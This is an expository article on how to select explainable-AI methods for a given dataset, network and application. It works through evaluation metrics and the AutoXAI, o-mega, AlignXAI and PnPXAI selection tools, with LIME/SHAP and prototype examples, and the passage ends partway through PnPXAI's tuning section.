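# Choosing an explainable AI method for a given dataset, network and application: whether one framework can do it

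## What an explanation method is and what choosing one involves

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that develops ways of showing people why a machine-learning model produced a particular output, or how the model behaves in general. Most of the demand for explanations concerns deep neural networks, whose outputs depend on millions of learned numbers that nobody can read as reasons. An explanation method (XAI method) is a procedure for producing an explanation, which may be a picture with some regions highlighted, a few typical examples, groups of similar image fragments, a set of rules or a written sentence. Researchers have published a very large number of these methods but have not agreed on how to choose among them for a given dataset, network and purpose. A selection framework would make that choice systematically, using the dataset, the network and the user's needs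 to recommend a method.

### One classifier, three explanations

*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes an image classifier from a master's project by Zofia Frackowiak. She trained a convolutional neural network on photographs of ten kinds of animal, including zebras, elephants and crocodiles, and examined RISE, ProtoPNet and ACE as explanation methods for the task. Suppose a user submits a photograph and the output is "zebra".

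RISE returns a saliency map, or heat map. It hides random parts of the photograph many times, records the zebra score each time, and colours each pixel according to how high the score tends to be when that pixel is visible. This makes it an attribution method, one that gives each input feature a number for its influence on the output. The map shows the user where in this photograph the evidence lay. If it highlights the animal's flank, the user knows that the flank mattered, but not whether the stripes, the black and white, or the outline of the body made it matter.

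ProtoPNet explains a classification using prototypes, which are examples or parts of examples typical of what the model associates with a class. The network learns these parts during training and classifies a new photograph by how closely its regions resemble them. For a photograph of a zebra, the user might see the zebra's flank beside a similar patch from a training photograph. The network computes this similarity, and a person may not see what the two patches have in common.

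ACE is a clustering method. It cuts many zebra photographs into segments and groups the segments that produce similar activity inside the network. One group may contain stripes, another muzzles and a third perhaps dry grass, and each group gets a score for its importance to the class. The user learns how the network recognises zebras in general, but little about any one photograph. A high score for the grass group would suggest that the network partly relies on the savannah background. One heat map with some colour on the grass might raise the same suspicion, but the user would have to look through many heat maps to know whether this happened regularly.

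Users have other questions too. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), which proposes a single vocabulary for describing all explanation methods, lists why, why-not, what-if, how-to and global-pattern questions. A rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change has a how-to question, and none of the three explanations above would help much. The usual tool is a counterfactual, a minimally altered input that would have received a different output. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) concludes that each question needs its own approach, though one method can sometimes serve for several, and that no method suits every case.

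### The terms that sort the methods

Post hoc methods explain a trained model, while built-in explanations are part of the model's design. RISE and ACE are post hoc. ProtoPNet's prototypes are built in, so anyone who wants them has to train that kind of network. Zhong argues that even if a built-in explanation shows the real mechanism, somebody still has to select and communicate the relevant part, and that neither a transparent model nor a plausible post hoc picture automatically meets the recipient's need.

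Model-agnostic methods need only a model's inputs and outputs, while model-specific ones need a certain architecture or access to the model's internals. RISE uses only the scores a model gives to altered photographs, so it would work on any image classifier, whereas ACE uses activity from inside the network. SHAP, which divides a model's output among the input features by a formula from game theory, has both a model-agnostic version and a model-specific one called TreeSHAP, which uses the structure of decision trees.

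A local explanation concerns a single output, and a global one concerns the model's overall behaviour. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) give the reasons for rejecting one loan application as an example of the first, and the key features that govern galaxy formation as an example of the second. They hypothesised that scientists and people looking for bias need global explanations, while people who must justify a decision need local ones. The distinction is not sharp, since averaging local attributions over a dataset gives a rough global picture.

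### How the dataset, the network and the application limit the choice

The dataset limits the choice mainly through its modality, or kind of input (images, 3D volumes, text, tables or time series). A heat map suits an image because neighbouring pixels belong together. The columns of a table have no such order, so their importance scores are better shown as a ranked list. Modality also affects how a feature can be hidden. One can blur a region of a photograph, swap a word in a text for a synonym, or replace a value in a table with the column's average, and the method used can change the results considerably. The dataset's size matters because prototypes and clusters need enough examples, and because SHAP compares each case with a background sample that has to represent the population.

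Annotations are a separate constraint. If people have outlined the zebra in every photograph, a researcher can check whether the heat map falls inside the outline. This test is very popular but risky, because if a bad model relies on the grass instead of the zebra, an accurate heat map will highlight the grass and get a low score.

The network's architecture and the access a user has to it limit which methods can run. The simplest heat map is the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel, or how fast the zebra score changes as the pixel changes. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network. Chaszczewicz (2023) points out in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that this works for any differentiable model, which includes neural networks generally but not, for example, an ordinary random forest. Grad-CAM, a popular refinement, also needs the feature maps of a final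 convolutional layer. Methods that display attention weights need a network with an attention mechanism. If the model sits behind a company's interface that returns only labels and scores, methods that read gradients or activations can't be used.

Whether anyone can retrain the network often depends on money. Stefanowski reports that he and his colleagues found that face classifiers consistently misclassified people in neckties as not smiling. Building a new dataset and retraining from scratch would have been costly, so they looked for a way to remove the unwanted association from the existing network. Because they needed to know what to repair, they chose a heat-map method that colours the necktie and also identifies the neurons most closely tied to it.

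The application is harder to specify, since it involves people. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) lists 112 questions that domain experts, data analysts and data scientists might ask a system, and reports critical gaps in what current tools cover. Besides expertise, the user's available time matters. Doshi-Velez and Kim compare a decision at a patient's bedside, where the user must understand the explanation quickly, with the study of a large biological dataset, where a scientist may have hours or days. The scientist might have time to examine twenty groups of image fragments, but a heat map might suit a nurse at the bedside better.

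The choice also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that some systems need no explanation, either because bad outputs have no serious consequences or because long use has shown the system to be reliable; postal code sorting is one of their examples. A good selection framework should therefore be able to recommend no method. A bad explanation can also do harm. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of evaluation methods, notes that people tend to trust a prediction more when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation. Where errors are serious, an unreliable heat map could well be worse than no heat map.

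### What makes an explanation good

Four properties come up again and again, under varying names.

Faithfulness, or correctness, is how well an explanation reflects what the model computes. A common test deletes pixels from the photograph, starting with those the heat map ranks most important. If the map is faithful, the drop in the zebra score, f(x) − f(x′), should grow quickly, where f(x) is the score of the original photograph and f(x′) is the score after the deletion. The test can mislead because, when the stripes on the neck are enough for the network, deleting the stripes on the flank may leave the score unchanged even if the network was using both.

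Completeness is how much of the model's behaviour an explanation covers. One can test it by reversing the deletion test and removing the least important pixels first. The score should then stay high until many pixels are gone. Some attribution methods are designed to meet a stricter standard. Given a baseline input x₀, such as a black image, the attributions of all the pixels must add up to exactly f(x) − f(x₀), so that they explain the whole difference.

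Robustness, or continuity, is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. To measure it, one adds a little noise to the photograph, generates a new explanation and compares it with the original.

Complexity is how large or diffuse an explanation is. One can measure it for a heat map by counting the pixels whose importance exceeds a threshold.

A method can easily do well on one of these properties by sacrificing another. Dembinsky and colleagues give the example of a heat map that highlights the entire image. It is complete, since it leaves out no relevant pixel, but it is neither compact nor likely to be correct. A method that named the same concept for every input would be perfectly robust and very compact, but the user would learn nothing about the input from it.

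Plausibility, the usual term for whether an explanation looks right to a person, is different from all four. Chaszczewicz describes a 2018 experiment by Adebayo and colleagues that shows the difference. They trained a network on images of handwritten digits with random labels, so that it could do no better than guess, and then drew heat maps for it. Many of the methods still produced a sensible-looking map of the digit, much like the map for a properly trained network. Only two of the methods they examined fully passed both this test and a second one that randomised the network's weights. In 2021 Yona and Greenfeld qualified the result, arguing that failing the weights test shows a problem with a particular combination of method, network and task, and does not prove that the method is insensitive to the weights in every setting. Their correction is fair, but it gives little help to a user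 deciding whether to believe a particular map.

### Who does the testing

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted the ways of evaluating explanations into three levels, and most later work follows them.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations by having experts use them in the real task. If the explanations are for doctors, the researcher checks whether doctors make better diagnoses with them than without them. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that explanations written by other people are an important baseline. Application-grounded evaluation gives the most direct evidence available, but that evidence is also the slowest and most expensive to collect.

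Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and simpler tasks. Participants might choose the better of two explanations. They might use an explanation and an input to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Or they might say what change to the input would produce a different output. The last two tasks are more informative than the first, which only records a preference, because they test whether participants have understood something about the model.

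Functionally grounded evaluation replaces human judgement with a metric, a formula that turns one quality of an explanation into a number. The deletion test is an example. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered this level most appropriate once human experiments had validated the kind of model or the metric. Metrics are the most common form of evaluation in the literature. Stefanowski cites a survey of 381 XAI papers in which only 5% focused on evaluating the methods in depth.

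Besides their low cost, formulas are useful because a person looking at a heat map cannot tell whether the explanation method or the network has failed when, for example, the map for "zebra" highlights the grass. Dembinsky and colleagues conclude that evaluators should test faithfulness by formula and leave comprehensibility to human studies. But they also treat human studies as the gold standard for whether an explanation helps anyone, so a framework that only computed metrics would leave out what most users care about.

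### Metrics for each type of explanation

The review by Dembinsky and colleagues is the most thorough survey of the metrics so far. They collected 362 publications that each introduced a metric or a variant of one, and merged these into 41 groups of metrics that work in similar ways. They sorted the groups by how much each intervenes in the model or the data, by explanation type, and by seven desired properties: parsimony (low complexity), plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency across repeated runs, and efficiency. Fidelity includes both faithfulness and completeness, while coverage is whether the method can return a valid explanation for every input.

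Their five explanation types are feature attributions, examples, concepts, white-box surrogates (simple models, such as small decision trees, that imitate the complicated model) and natural-language explanations. Heat maps are attributions and prototypes are examples. Clusters have no category of their own, but the nearest is concepts, which fits ACE's groups of fragments fairly well.

| Explanation type | Metric groups with reported use | Including plausible but unreported use | For this type only |
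|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions | 25 | 25 | 3 |
| Examples | 15 | 25 | 9 |
| Concepts | 6 | 22 | 1 |
| White-box surrogates | 11 | 21 | 6 |
| Natural language | 2 | 17 | 0 |

Fifteen of the 41 groups could apply to all five types of explanation, including the size of the explanation, the time it takes to compute, and its stability under small changes to the input. Nineteen fit only one type, and the remaining seven fit two or three. Much of this overlap is only potential, because Dembinsky and colleagues marked many combinations as plausible without finding anyone who had tried them. No group has reported use with all three of attributions, examples and concepts. Six have reported use with both attributions and examples: size, running time, coverage, continuity, agreement between repeated runs, and agreement between different models. None of the six measures fidelity, which Dembinsky and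 colleagues consider the foundation of all the other properties.

The table overstates how well prototypes are covered. They share the examples category with counterfactuals, and most of the nine groups specific to that category concern whether a counterfactual's altered input really changes the output, whether the change is small, and whether a person could carry it out. These questions have no obvious meaning for a prototype such as an image patch showing part of a zebra.

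Even a shared metric may not give comparable numbers. Size applies to every type of explanation, but researchers count features for an attribution, examples for a set of prototypes and, at least in principle, concepts for a concept explanation. It is therefore unclear whether a heat map with 400 bright pixels is simpler than three prototypes. Doshi-Velez and Kim asked in 2017 how one might compare a model that is sparse in features with one that is sparse in prototypes. Any explanation can be measured by its file size in bytes, but that seems a poor guide to human effort, because a photograph takes up far more space than a paragraph and is often quicker to take in.

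### The four jobs of a selection framework

Chaszczewicz describes a gap between the technical problems that explanation methods solve and the real tasks practitioners hope to use them for. She traced the history of heat maps for images, attention weights for text and explanation methods for graphs, and found a similar pattern in each. Researchers present a method in a simple setting, and later experiments show its limits. Further tests then give mixed or contradictory results, which makes it hard to tell which variant suits which practical task. She concludes that none of these methods is reliable for every task. If that is right, the choice of method has to take the task into account from the start, and a unified framework has to do four things.

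Choosing an explanation method requires discarding those that cannot run. This mostly means checking each method's requirements against the data modality, the network's layers, access to gradients and whether the network can be retrained. For example, if nobody may retrain an animal classifier, ProtoPNet cannot be used.

The explanation method must match the user's question. An ecologist who suspects that the classifier relies on grass has a global question, which favours ACE, or perhaps heat maps combined over many photographs. A visitor who wants to know why the classifier labelled one blurry picture "zebra" has a local question. A common vocabulary such as Zhong's can help describe what each method offers, but as Zhong says, fitting a method into the vocabulary does not show that its explanations are faithful or that anyone understands them.

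A framework must score the remaining methods on comparable measures. If only heat-map methods remain, many metrics are available. If the ecologist's shortlist includes both heat maps and clusters, the deletion test is one of the few fidelity metrics that researchers have used on both attributions and concepts, though it may delete pixels for attributions and a pattern of internal activity for concepts. If the shortlist also includes prototypes, no established fidelity metric applies to all three.

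A framework must also rank the methods, which means deciding how much each property counts. Dembinsky and colleagues offer a rough default order: fidelity first, then continuity and consistency, then parsimony and plausibility, with coverage and efficiency as a bonus. They expect the order to change with the application, and they found no consensus on how to combine several scores into one. Doshi-Velez and Kim had earlier proposed a more empirical approach, using a matrix with real tasks as rows and explanation methods as columns. Each entry records how well the method served people doing the task. With enough entries, an algorithm could predict which methods would be promising for a new task, much as a shop predicts what a customer will like from the purchases of similar customers. They acknowledged that filling the matrix is difficult because every entry requires an evaluation in a real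 application.

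## AutoXAI: searching for the explanation with the best scores

AutoXAI is a program that takes a dataset, a trained model and a user's preferences and returns a ranked list of explanation methods, each with recommended settings. Cugny, Aligon and colleagues (2022), who presented it in *Why Should I Choose You?*, knew of no earlier software that automated the whole choice. They adapted the approach from automated machine learning (AutoML), in which a program trains many models with different settings and keeps the one that predicts best. AutoXAI generates many explanations and keeps the methods and settings that score best. Explanations, unlike predictions, usually can't be checked against known answers, so the ranking's usefulness depends heavily on what the scores measure.

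### From a user's needs to a shortlist

Cugny and colleagues illustrate the process with two invented people. Bob is a physician who uses a neural network as a decision aid and wants explanations for some rare cases. Alice, a data scientist in the same laboratory, has the network and its training data and must find him an explanation method.

Alice first describes the context, which includes the dataset, the model, and Bob's needs and constraints. His needs are what he wants explained and in what form. He wants to know why the network made a particular prediction and to see how each of the patient's measurements influenced it. His constraints are the properties the explanation should have. It must be faithful because the stakes are high, robust because blood measurements are noisy, and compact because Bob is busy. Alice gives each property a weight. The default is 1, and a weight of 0 removes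 the property from the calculation.

Alice then picks a ready-made question from a published question bank and an explanation type from a list, and the program keeps only the methods in its library whose tags match both. The same tags determine which metrics apply. If she picks Bob's question, "Why this prediction?", and a summary of feature influences, two methods remain, LIME and Kernel SHAP. Both are model-agnostic, so Alice does not have to consider the network's architecture. She would have to if the library were larger, and a later tool, PnPXAI, does filter methods by architecture.

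For each remaining method, AutoXAI searches for good hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before the method runs, such as the number of features to show. An optimiser proposes settings, the method generates explanations with them, and an evaluator scores the explanations and combines the scores into one number. The optimiser uses that number to choose the next settings. Cugny and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical estimate of how the score depends on the settings and tries those that look most promising. They set the search to 25 rounds.

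### LIME and Kernel SHAP

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, approximates a complicated model near one case with a simple model. It makes many altered copies of the patient's record, gets the network's output for each, and fits a weighted sum of at most K features to those outputs. The fit minimises Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))², where f(z) is the network's output for an altered copy z, g(z) is the simple model's output, and π(z) is a weight that is larger when z is more like the original. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

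Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to examine a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It classified 94% of held-out messages correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. The researchers also acknowledged that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

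Kernel SHAP uses the same kind of regression with different weights. Its target is the Shapley value from game theory, which is a feature's average effect on the output over all the orders in which one could reveal the features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that LIME's regression returns exactly these values if the weight of each altered copy is

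(M − 1) / [C(M, s) · s · (M − s)],

where M is the number of features, s is the number that keep their original values, and C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features from M. Closeness to the original no longer matters. With ten features, a copy that keeps one or nine of them gets a weight of 0.1, and a copy that keeps five gets about 0.0014, or a seventieth as much. The formula gives infinite weight to the copies that keep all the features or none, which enforces completeness in the strict sense, with contributions that add up exactly.

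Lundberg and Lee argued for this choice by proving that, among explanations that add up feature contributions, only Shapley values match the model's output for the case, give nothing to absent features, and never lower a feature's contribution when the model changes to rely on it more. However, the guarantee depends on how one hides a feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a 2026 taxonomy of these methods, points out that Kernel SHAP by default fills in hidden features from fixed reference data, as if the features were independent. Features in medical data often depend on each other, so Kernel SHAP may run the network on combinations of values that no patient could have.

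### Scoring the explanations of a diabetes model

Bob's example uses records of 442 diabetes patients, with ten features each, and a small neural network that predicts how far the disease will progress. AutoXAI scores the explanations on three metrics.

The robustness measure comes from *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018). For each patient's record x, the program searches for the nearby record x′ that maximises ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, the change in the explanation e divided by the change in the record. A large value means that two similar patients can get very different explanations.

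*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) defines infidelity, which measures how well the attributions predict changes in the network's output. The program subtracts a random change I from the record x, multiplies the change in each feature by that feature's attribution, and adds up the results to predict the change in output. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual changes, E[(I·e − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²].

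The third metric is simply the number of features in the explanation.

Because these numbers are in different units, AutoXAI rescales each metric using the results so far, starting with the scores of the methods at their default settings. In the rankings, higher is always better. The combined score is

A = (1/c′) Σ w · sc(m),

where m is a metric's raw value, sc is the rescaling, w is the user's weight for the property, and c′ is the number of properties. Alice gives robustness a weight of 1, fidelity 2 and compactness 0.5. One-feature LIME therefore scores (0.727 + 2 × 0.833 + 0.5 × 1.351) / 3 = 1.023 and ranks first.

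| Method and number of features | Robustness | Fidelity | Compactness | Combined score | Combined score with fidelity weight 5 (our calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, 1 | 0.727 | 0.833 | 1.351 | 1.023 | 1.86 |
| LIME, 3 | 0.703 | 0.991 | 0.745 | 1.019 | 2.01 |
| LIME, 5 | 0.682 | 1.068 | 0.139 | 0.963 | 2.03 |
| SHAP, 1 | 0.310 | −0.924 | 1.351 | −0.287 | −1.21 |
| SHAP, 3 | −0.319 | −0.975 | 0.745 | −0.633 | −1.61 |
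| SHAP, 5 | 0.014 | −1.000 | 0.139 | −0.639 | −1.64 |

The last column is our own calculation, not the paper's. If Alice raises the fidelity weight from 2 to 5, five-feature LIME overtakes one-feature LIME, by 2.03 to 1.86. The recommendation would already change to three-feature LIME once the weight passed about 2.07. These figures cover only the settings that Cugny and colleagues listed, and a new search with the changed weights might find better ones. But Alice is unlikely to know whether Bob values fidelity 2 or 2.1 times as much as robustness.

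The formula divides by the number of properties, not by the sum of the weights, so raising the weight on any positive score raises the total. The higher totals in the last column therefore do not mean that the explanations have improved, and only totals calculated with the same weights are comparable.

Cugny and colleagues recommend that Bob compare explanations of several lengths for the same patient and decide which he prefers, using the scores as a guide rather than simply accepting the top one. They also warn that a very short explanation can hide a bias in the model. That seems right, and it means that Bob should choose the number of features, which separates the top three rows, partly by looking at the explanations himself.

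### A different ranking on a similar dataset

Cugny and colleagues repeated the search on the Pima Indians dataset, which has eight features per patient, using the same kind of network to predict whether a patient has diabetes. One-feature LIME again scored highest, at 1.412, but one-feature SHAP was second at 1.282, far ahead of three-feature LIME at 0.361. Five-feature SHAP also scored higher than five-feature LIME. On the first dataset, by contrast, every SHAP setting shown scored lower than every LIME setting.

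The effect of explanation length also differed between the datasets. LIME's fidelity score rose from 0.833 with one feature to 1.068 with five on the first dataset, but fell from 1.435 to −0.481 on Pima, where a greater weight on fidelity would therefore have favoured the shortest explanation instead of the longest. Both datasets are small tables of diabetes patients, so a difference this large suggests that advice from someone else's benchmark could easily be wrong. This is a good reason to run the comparison on one's own data and model.

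The reason for SHAP's poor fidelity on the first dataset is less clear. Cugny and colleagues suggest that the network may make little use of relationships between features, or may use them in a way that Kernel SHAP's linear approximation does not detect. A shortage of altered copies is very unlikely to be the cause, because ten features can be kept or hidden in only 1,024 combinations, and all the SHAP settings in the table used more copies than that.

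Another possible cause is the metric itself. Yeh and colleagues distinguish attributions that act as slopes, which one multiplies by a change in the feature to predict the change in the output, from attributions that are already contributions to the output. They advise comparing the two kinds separately. For example, suppose a model with one feature computes f(x) = 3x, the feature's average is 0, and the patient's value is 2. The slope is 3, while the SHAP value, by Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models, is 3 × (2 − 0) = 6. If the feature falls by 0.1, the output falls by 0.3. Multiplying the slope by 0.1 gives exactly 0.3, but multiplying the SHAP value by 0.1 gives 0.6, so SHAP gets a worse infidelity score even though its value is correct. If AutoXAI applies the infidelity formula as printed to the raw SHAP values, some of SHAP's deficit may come from this mismatch. Whether LIME's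 coefficients behave like slopes depends on how the software encodes the columns of a table.

The score also depends on the kind of perturbation. Cugny and colleagues added uniform random noise to the record. Yeh and colleagues proved that different perturbations make different explanations optimal. Very small changes to one feature at a time favour the gradient. If random groups of features are set to zero, with the same probabilities that Kernel SHAP uses as weights, the best possible explanation is the Shapley value converted to a slope. SHAP would therefore score much better on a version of the metric that used these perturbations.

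Other fidelity metrics would add to the disagreement. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) compared infidelity with comprehensiveness, a form of the deletion test, and sufficiency, which instead keeps only the features that the explanation selected. They proved that any two of the three metrics can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the choice of metric should be justified by the setting, including what the explanation is meant to show about the model. Alice's weight of 2 for fidelity therefore applies to only one metric, computed with one kind of noise.

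The evidence on robustness is also mixed. Cugny and colleagues note that their result agrees with that of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, who found SHAP less robust than LIME on some other datasets. But the 2021 comparison *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* found the opposite with a similar metric for two simpler models, logistic regression and naive Bayes. The model being explained also matters. On a toy dataset with two features, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that SHAP and LIME both gave stable explanations of a linear classifier but unstable ones of a neural network.

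### Prototypes for a spam filter

In the other use case, a fictional security manager named Charli has trained a neural network to block spam in a laboratory's chat service. A colleague complains that the filter blocked a legitimate message, and Charli wants to know what the misclassified messages look like. Examples can answer this question, so AutoXAI searches for prototypes, which here are a small set of real messages that represent the rest.

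The three candidate methods are K-medoids, MMD-critic and Protodash. K-medoids is a clustering algorithm that divides the messages into groups and picks one message as the centre of each, keeping the distances between the centre and the other members small. MMD-critic picks prototypes whose distribution is as close as possible to that of the data, and it also returns "criticisms", which are messages that the prototypes represent poorly. Protodash generalises MMD-critic and weights each prototype by its importance. K-medoids was not invented as an explanation method, but the same metrics apply to all three because each returns a list of messages.

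Cugny and colleagues devised the first metric, non-representativeness, which is the average distance from a message to its nearest prototype. The second, diversity, is the average distance between pairs of prototypes, and a low value means that some are redundant. The third is the number of prototypes. Charli gives the three metrics weights of 2, 1 and 2.

| Method and number of prototypes | Representativeness | Diversity | Compactness | Combined score |
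|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-medoids, 16 | 0.904 | 0.248 | −0.303 | 0.483 |
| MMD-critic, 13 | 0.463 | 0.412 | 0.030 | 0.466 |
| Protodash, 11 | 0.224 | 0.201 | 0.251 | 0.384 |
| MMD-critic, 5 | −0.660 | 0.589 | 0.917 | 0.367 |
| k-medoids, 5 | −0.444 | 0.048 | 0.917 | 0.331 |
| Protodash, 5 | −0.580 | 0.092 | 0.917 | 0.255 |

K-medoids scores best on representativeness, as expected, because it minimises almost the same quantity that the metric measures. It also ranks first overall, but by our calculation, raising the weight on the number of prototypes from 2 to 2.5 would be enough to put MMD-critic with five prototypes first, with 0.52 against 0.48 for the best k-medoids setting in the table. The choice of method therefore depends on the weights here, whereas changing them in the diabetes example only altered the length of LIME's explanation.

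One prototype of the legitimate messages that the filter blocked reads "Unlimited texts. Limited minutes." A prototype of the spam that it let through begins "Money i have won wining number 946". Charli can show these prototypes to colleagues and look for similar messages in the training data.

However, none of the three metrics measures fidelity to the network. Charli used the network only to sort the messages into four groups, according to whether they were spam or legitimate and whether the network had classified them correctly. The prototype methods then worked on a table of word weights, while the network used a different numerical representation, so two messages that are similar in the table may be quite different in the network's representation. The prototypes therefore show what kinds of message the filter gets wrong, which was Charli's question, but not what in those messages caused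 the errors.

### Why 0.483 is not worse than 1.023

K-medoids had the best score in the spam example, 0.483, and LIME had the best score in the first diabetes example, 1.023. The difference between these scores doesn't show that LIME's explanations are better, or that Alice's explanation is good and Charli's is mediocre.

LIME's total includes robustness and fidelity, while the k-medoids total includes representativeness and diversity. Both include compactness, but in different units.

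The rescaling would be a problem even if the metrics were the same. An explanation with five features has a scaled compactness of 0.139 on the first diabetes dataset but −0.383 on Pima, and one with five prototypes gets 0.917 in the spam example. These scores depend on which other explanations the program has already tried, so they are only useful for comparing explanations within the same search.

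AutoXAI therefore ranks methods only within one explanation type. If Bob were unsure whether he wanted a list of influential measurements or a few similar patients, he would have to decide before the search started, without a score to help him. Someone choosing between heat maps, prototypes and clusters would likewise have to make the largest part of the choice themselves. K-medoids is a partial exception, but only because AutoXAI treats its output as a set of prototypes. Evaluating the groups themselves would require other metrics.

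AutoXAI's relative score also sets no minimum standard, so one explanation will rank first even if every candidate is unfaithful, and the formula can't recommend using no explanation. Because the formula adds the scores up, brevity can make up for poor fidelity. One-feature SHAP is the best of the SHAP settings on the first diabetes dataset despite a fidelity score of −0.924, largely because it is short. A user who needs a minimum level of fidelity would have to set it separately.

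### Making the search fast enough

A search like this generates and scores explanations hundreds or thousands of times, and some metrics are slow to compute. On a laptop, scoring LIME's robustness on the first diabetes dataset took 488 seconds for one choice of settings. Twenty-five rounds at that speed would take more than three hours for one method and one metric.

Cugny and colleagues adapted three shortcuts from AutoML. With sampling, the program explains only some of the cases. With early stopping, it stops scoring more explanations once the score stabilizes, or ends the search once the best result stops improving. With information sharing, it saves intermediate results for later rounds. To score robustness, it saves the nearby records that changed earlier explanations the most and tries them again, instead of searching for the worst neighbour from scratch.

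Early stopping alone cut the robustness calculation from 488 seconds to 17, and information sharing alone cut it to 34. Together they cut it to 1.2 seconds, and cut the infidelity calculation from 11.8 seconds to 0.35. The average scores changed little, but individual scores became less consistent. The standard deviation rose from 0.64 to 3.12 for robustness (average roughly −70) and from 0.06 to 0.6 for infidelity (average about −5). Cugny and colleagues used both shortcuts in the diabetes search, so the gap of 0.004 between one-feature and three-feature LIME is probably too small to mean anything.

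### More methods and learned weights

Cugny and colleagues tested two explanation methods for feature influences and three for prototypes, but none for images. Alice, Bob and Charli are fictional, so the experiment doesn't show that a doctor makes better decisions with the top-ranked explanation than with the one below it. In the longer term, Cugny and colleagues aim to run a trial in a real setting, with feedback from users.

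A successor called o-mega extends the approach to text. In *o-MEGA*, Kriš, Kopčan and colleagues (2025) tested it with eleven attribution methods on a network that matches social media posts with claims that fact-checkers have already examined. The user sets weights for faithfulness and plausibility. Plausibility measures how closely the words a method highlights match those that human annotators marked in 512 pairs of posts and claims. With equal weights, Occlusion, which hides a few words at a time and records the effect, came first with an average score of 0.819. Across the eleven methods, faithfulness ranged only from 0.927 to 0.967, while plausibility ranged from 0.354 to 0.675, so the ranking mostly reflects agreement with the annotators.

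The method that o-mega selected also depended on how it searched. When Kriš and colleagues combined the two criteria into one score, all three search algorithms chose Saliency, a gradient method. When they kept the criteria separate, two algorithms chose Occlusion and two chose Saliency. Dembinsky and colleagues note that an explanation method that is very sensitive to its hyperparameters may be unstable, and that users can't see this if a search reports only the best settings.

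*PREF-XAI*, a 2026 paper on rule-based explanations, proposes a way to replace the hand-set weights. The user ranks a small set of candidate explanations, and the software works out from the ranking how much each criterion matters to that user. Bob would probably find this easier than choosing between weights of 2 and 2.1.

AlignXAI, a program Amare presents in a poster of the same name, instead estimates the weights from the user's choices of the better explanation in a series of pairs. Amare compared its rankings with AutoXAI's on three tabular datasets and four kinds of model, using rank correlation to measure how well each matched the preferences of simulated users (1 means identical order and 0 means no relation). For the top three explanations, with all the metrics in use, AlignXAI scored between 0.45 and 0.86 and AutoXAI between about 0 and 0.43. Most of the improvement came within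 the first 10 to 20 comparisons per case.

When the only properties were correctness, robustness and compactness, as in Alice's example, AlignXAI still did better in 34 of 36 comparisons, though often by small margins on one dataset. These results show how badly fixed weights can fit a user with different priorities. But Amare's simulated users judged each explanation by a weighted sum of its metric scores, with some random noise in their choices, which is the kind of preference AlignXAI is designed to learn. Real doctors may care about something none of the metrics measures, such as whether the explanation mentions a symptom they had overlooked.

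## PnPXAI and multi-criteria ranking: filtering by network and weighing many criteria

AutoXAI chose from only a few methods, none of which needed access to a network's internals. With a larger library, many methods will not run on a given network, and a user who cares about many criteria needs a way to combine them. Two tools from 2025 each address one of these problems. PnPXAI, from the Korean university KAIST, inspects the network to find which methods can run on it. A tool from the Technical University of Košice in Slovakia focuses on combining the criteria into a ranking, which it computes with ten different formulas.

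### How PnPXAI finds the methods that can run

*PnPXAI* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that needs only a trained model and its data. The program first traces the model's computation graph, the record of which operations feed into which, and notes the layer types. It then uses a table to select the explanation methods that support both the data's modality and the network's architecture.

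| Methods | Modalities | Architectures |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, Kernel SHAP | Images, text, tables, time series | Linear, convolutional, recurrent, transformer, decision trees |
| Gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, LRP and four others | Images, text, time series | Linear, convolutional, recurrent, transformer |
| Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM | Images, time series | Convolutional |
| Attention Rollout, Transformer Attribution | Images, text | Transformer |

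Suppose ResNet50, a convolutional network, is used to answer written questions about pictures. Grad-CAM works with this network but doesn't handle text, and Attention Rollout handles both pictures and text but needs a transformer, so neither fits. Kim and colleagues report that nine methods remain after unsuitable ones are filtered out.

The graph also helps to run some of the methods. LRP, for example, passes the output score backwards through the network using a particular rule for each type of layer, so the program has to identify each layer's type. This lets PnPXAI offer methods that AutoXAI could not. Users can add their own methods by entering the modalities and architectures for each in the table.

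The table and library behind the filter limit how good its suggestions can be. For a decision tree, it offers LIME and Kernel SHAP but not TreeSHAP, which is faster and designed for trees.

### Tuning each method on one score

PnPXAI next tunes the remaining methods by grid search, which tries every combination of settings from a preset list. By default it keeps the settings with the highest ABPC, the area between perturbation curves. To compute it, the program runs the deletion test and its reverse in steps and records the class probability after each step. The formula, from the code on OpenXAIProject's *Complexity* page in the program's documentation, is

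ABPC = (1/K) Σ (p_least,k − p_most,k),

where K is the number of steps (10 by default), and p_least,k and p_most,k are the probabilities after step k when the least or the most important pixels go first.

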